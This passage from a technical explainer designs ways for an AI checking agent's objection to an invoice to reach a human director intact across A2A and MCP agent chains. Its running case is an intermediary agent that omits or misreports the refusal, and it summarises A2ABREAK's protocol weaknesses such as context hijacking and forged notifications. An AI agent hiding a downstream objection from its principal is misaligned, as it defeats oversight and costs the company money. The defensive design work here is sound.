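`objector` records who objected, because an objection that reaches A would otherwise look like B's. `objectsTo` names the work in question. While working on permissions, AGNTCY found that neither tasks nor messages in A2A have a field for this, so someone who finds only the identifier "task-88" and the state "rejected" cannot tell what C rejected. `requestedAction` preserves the phone call, which was the first detail lost when B summarised. `intendedReader` can name a person several steps up, which MCP's `audience` annotation cannot do.

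In A2A, the record goes into the metadata of the status message, under the extension's address:

```json
{"state": "TASK_STATE_REJECTED",
 "message": {
   "messageId": "msg-c-1", "taskId": "task-88", "contextId": "ctx-12",
   "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
   "parts": [{"text": "I will not clear invoice 0412. The bank account does not match the contract."}],
   "extensions": ["https://example.org/objection/v1"],
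   "metadata": {
     "https://example.org/objection/v1": {
       "objector": "agent-c",
       "...": "the other five fields"}}}}
```

Artifacts have the same two fields, `extensions` and `metadata`, so C can attach a second copy to an artifact in case B's software discards status messages. In MCP, the record goes into the result's `_meta`:

```json
{"resultType": "complete",
 "content": [{"type": "text",
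   "text": "I will not clear invoice 0412. The bank account does not match the contract."}],
 "isError": true,
 "_meta": {
   "org.example/objection": {
     "objector": "agent-c",
     "...": "the other five fields"}}}
```

C should keep the plain text in both versions, because B's model may never see the metadata.

The record is the same JSON object in both protocols. If C answers B over MCP and B answers A over A2A, B's code can copy the record into its reply to A without passing it through a language model. C can also attach the record to a rejected task, a question, or a completed task that comes with a warning, so B's software only needs to check whether the reply contains a record. Like FIPA's `refuse`, the format pairs a label for software with a reason for people.

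### Every link has to adopt it

`forwardUnchanged` is only a request unless the extension's rules make it mandatory, and even then it binds only agents that have accepted the extension. C can refuse to work for B if B has not declared support, but it cannot impose the same condition on A, because A and C have never exchanged a message.

| Link | Does C's requirement apply? | What else has to happen |
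|---|---|---|
| C to B | Yes | B's code has to follow the rules it has declared |
| B to A | No | B has to require the extension too, and A has to declare it |
| A to the director | No, since A2A does not cover this link | A's screen has to show the record |

If A does not know the extension, it will probably ignore the record, much as A2A software SHOULD ignore any field it does not recognise. B's declaration that it supports the extension also proves very little, because B's developer can add the extension's address to a header in one line without writing the forwarding code, and C cannot see what B sent to A.

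The extension's author could add a rule that any agent accepting objection records from agents further down the chain must also require the extension from its own clients. The requirement would then spread up the chain automatically. But B would have to turn away every client that had not adopted the extension, including clients whose work never produces an objection. B's developer might well prefer a checker that imposes fewer conditions, and one that never objects would impose the fewest. A2A's guide recommends making an extension compulsory only if it is fundamental to an agent's function or security.

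Software between the agents can also interfere. Affinidi's *Protocol extension elements* describes a gateway that can allow, strip or reject each extension in either direction. The same product can reject incoming requests that lack a particular extension, which would help a company require the objection record in requests to its own agents. That check covers only requests, so it would not detect a reply that lacks the record.

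An extension is therefore most realistic where one organisation runs A, B and C, or can require it in its suppliers' contracts. It works least well when B picks an unfamiliar checker from a catalogue.

### Reading C's record directly

If the director's software can read task-88 on C's server, B's summary matters much less. A2A already has the method for it:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 31, "method": "GetTask",
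 "params": {"id": "task-88"}}
```

The reply contains the state, C's status message and any artifacts, in C's own words. But the director's software needs to know that task-88 exists, and B is the agent that has the identifier. `ListTasks` gets around this, because it can ask C for every task with a given state:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 32, "method": "ListTasks",
 "params": {"status": "TASK_STATE_REJECTED",
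            "statusTimestampAfter": "2026-12-03T00:00:00Z"}}
```

This returns the rejections since midnight that the caller is allowed to see, whether or not B mentioned them. It would miss a warning on a completed task, and a refusal that C sent as a plain message without opening a task.

A third method, `SubscribeToTask`, streams updates as they happen. Several clients may follow the same task, and each MUST receive the same events in the same order. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* suggests this for team members watching one long task. But the server refuses a subscription to a task that has already ended. C's check takes two minutes, so the director's software would have to get the task's identifier almost at once or use `GetTask` instead.

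MCP offers less. An ordinary tool call leaves no task to read. With the Tasks extension, a client that has a task's identifier can ask for its status and result. But the July 2026 redesign removed the method for listing tasks, so the director's software would depend on B for the identifier.

Direct access would be most useful as a condition for payment. The company's bank software could hold every invoice until it has read a clearance on C's server. If B then leaves out C's refusal, the omission delays the payment instead of losing the company 48,000 euros. The software has to read the clearance itself and any attached objection record, because "completed" alone does not show whether C cleared the invoice.

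### Who has to grant access

C's operator decides who may read C's tasks. A2A servers MUST check permission on every request, but each agent sets its own policy. Access could depend on a user's identity, a role, project membership, or the caller's organisation. Ghumare warns developers that knowing a task's identifier should not be enough to read it.

Because a caller without permission also gets "task not found", the director's software cannot conclude from that answer that there was no objection.

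C's operator also has no automatic way of learning that the director is entitled to look. In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) searched A2A for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit without breaking any rule. They used language models to turn the specification into a map of 37 states and 76 transitions, generated possible attacks from it, and confirmed 11 weaknesses by hand. One is that identity is not carried through delegation. Each agent can identify only its immediate caller, so C can identify B but not A or the director.

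Someone therefore has to set up the access in advance, most likely through a contract between the director's company and C's operator. Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed token that would carry the original principal's identity down the chain. They want the protocol to define the token because it only works if every participant enforces it. A rule about forwarding objections should be part of the protocol for the same reason.

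A2A also lets a client start a new task in an existing context, and the specification has no rule about who owns a context. If A knew the identifier `ctx-12`, it could ask C, "Did you object to any of this month's invoices?", and C might answer from its conversation with B. Lotfi and colleagues count this among the most serious weaknesses they found, since a stranger could ask the same question. Their proposed fix would require A to get permission from the context's owner, in this case B.

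### Sending updates past B

A2A can also send C's updates to the director's company without anyone having to ask for them. When B sends the invoice to C, it can include a web address for notifications:

```json
"configuration": {
  "taskPushNotificationConfig": {
    "url": "https://audit.example.com/objections",
    "authentication": {"scheme": "Bearer",
                       "credentials": "secret-for-this-task"}}}
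```

If C's server supports push notifications, it sends each update on the task to that address. The address could belong to an audit system at the director's company rather than to B. C's rejection and its reasons would then reach the audit system without passing through B.

This needs less from C's operator than direct reading does, because the audit system needs no account on C's server. Most of the weaknesses are on B's side:

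- B has to register the address, and it can delete the registration later.
- B chose the secret, so B could also use it to send the audit system a false notification.
- The receiver MUST check that a notification belongs to a task it expects. The audit system did not create task-88, so somebody has to tell it what to expect.

C's server MUST attempt delivery at least once, but it may give up after repeated failures. It SHOULD refuse addresses on private networks, so the audit system needs a public address. Nobody has to prove that they own the address they register, another weakness that Lotfi and colleagues list. This lets B direct updates to the director's company, but a careless or hostile B could also direct them to anyone else.

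C might not need B at all. The specification mentions that an agent seeking authorization may have other means, such as messaging a human directly. If C's operator had the director's contact details, C could send an email. AGNTCY's identity service already has a related feature that lets an administrator mark a tool as needing approval. When an agent calls that tool, the service stops the call and notifies a person's registered device. The notification shows the calling agent, the agent it called and the tool, but not C's reasons.

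### Linking the records

None of this tells the director's company which of C's tasks belong to its own request. Trace identifiers can do that. MCP has three `_meta` keys for them, `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`. A request from B to C could include:

```json
"_meta": {
  "traceparent": "00-5c1e7a90b3d24f6880a1c2d3e4f50617-9b2d4c6e8f1a3b57-01"}
```

The longest number identifies the whole chain of work, and the next one identifies the step that made this call. If A creates the longest number when the director asks for the month's invoices, and B copies it into its calls to C, all the resulting records share it. An A2A extension called Traceability similarly adds what Kang and Diponegoro describe as correlation identifiers.

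A shared number gives the director's company an independent reason to expect a response from C. If the trace shows 30 calls to C and B reports 29 clearances, one result is missing.

But the number only links records, and someone still needs permission to read them. Ghumare points out that developers instrument each layer separately, so one request that crosses from A2A into MCP may leave traces in several systems. B can also start a new trace, deliberately or because its developer never wrote the code to copy the old one, and C's work then appears unrelated to the director's request.

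### What openness costs

Direct access to task records gives away some of what A2A's principle of opaque execution protects.

B may have the most to lose. Its messages to C can contain other clients' invoices, and a record that A can read reveals which checker B uses. A could then hire C directly and stop paying B. C's operator risks revealing its fraud rules to anyone who reads its detailed reasons. The suppliers are affected too, because their bank details and contracts would reach another company.

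C's operator can reduce the exposure. C's server may leave the message history out of its answers, and `ListTasks` omits artifacts unless the caller asks for them. The director's software could then receive the task state and the objection record without the contract or B's messages. The director would have less evidence than C, but enough to decide whether to phone a supplier.

Within one company these drawbacks are small, and the finance department arguably should have been able to read the records anyway. Between companies, B and C would probably agree to give only narrow access, such as to rejections of invoices above a certain amount.

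### Signed cards, unsigned objections

A2A defines digital signatures only for the agent card. C's operator may sign the card, and clients SHOULD verify a signature before trusting the card. A valid signature shows that the card came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has changed it since, but not that C is good at checking invoices. Ghumare points out that the client still has to decide whether to delegate work to that organisation.

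The objection itself has no such protection. Google Cloud's field reference lists a `signatures` field for the agent card but none for messages or artifacts. Encryption protects C's words only on the way to B, which then writes its own message to A. MCP's list of changes for July 2026 does not add signatures to results either. The director could therefore verify who published C's agent card but not whether C wrote the sentence about the bank account.

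The objection record still lacks a signature. With one, A or the director could check that C wrote the record and that B had not changed it, even after several relays. B could still add its own comments beside it. A2A's guide mentions message signing as an example of an extension worth making compulsory, but the example extensions it lists do not include one for signing. A signature would not stop B from dropping the whole record, and removing a supplier's account number from the record would invalidate the signature.
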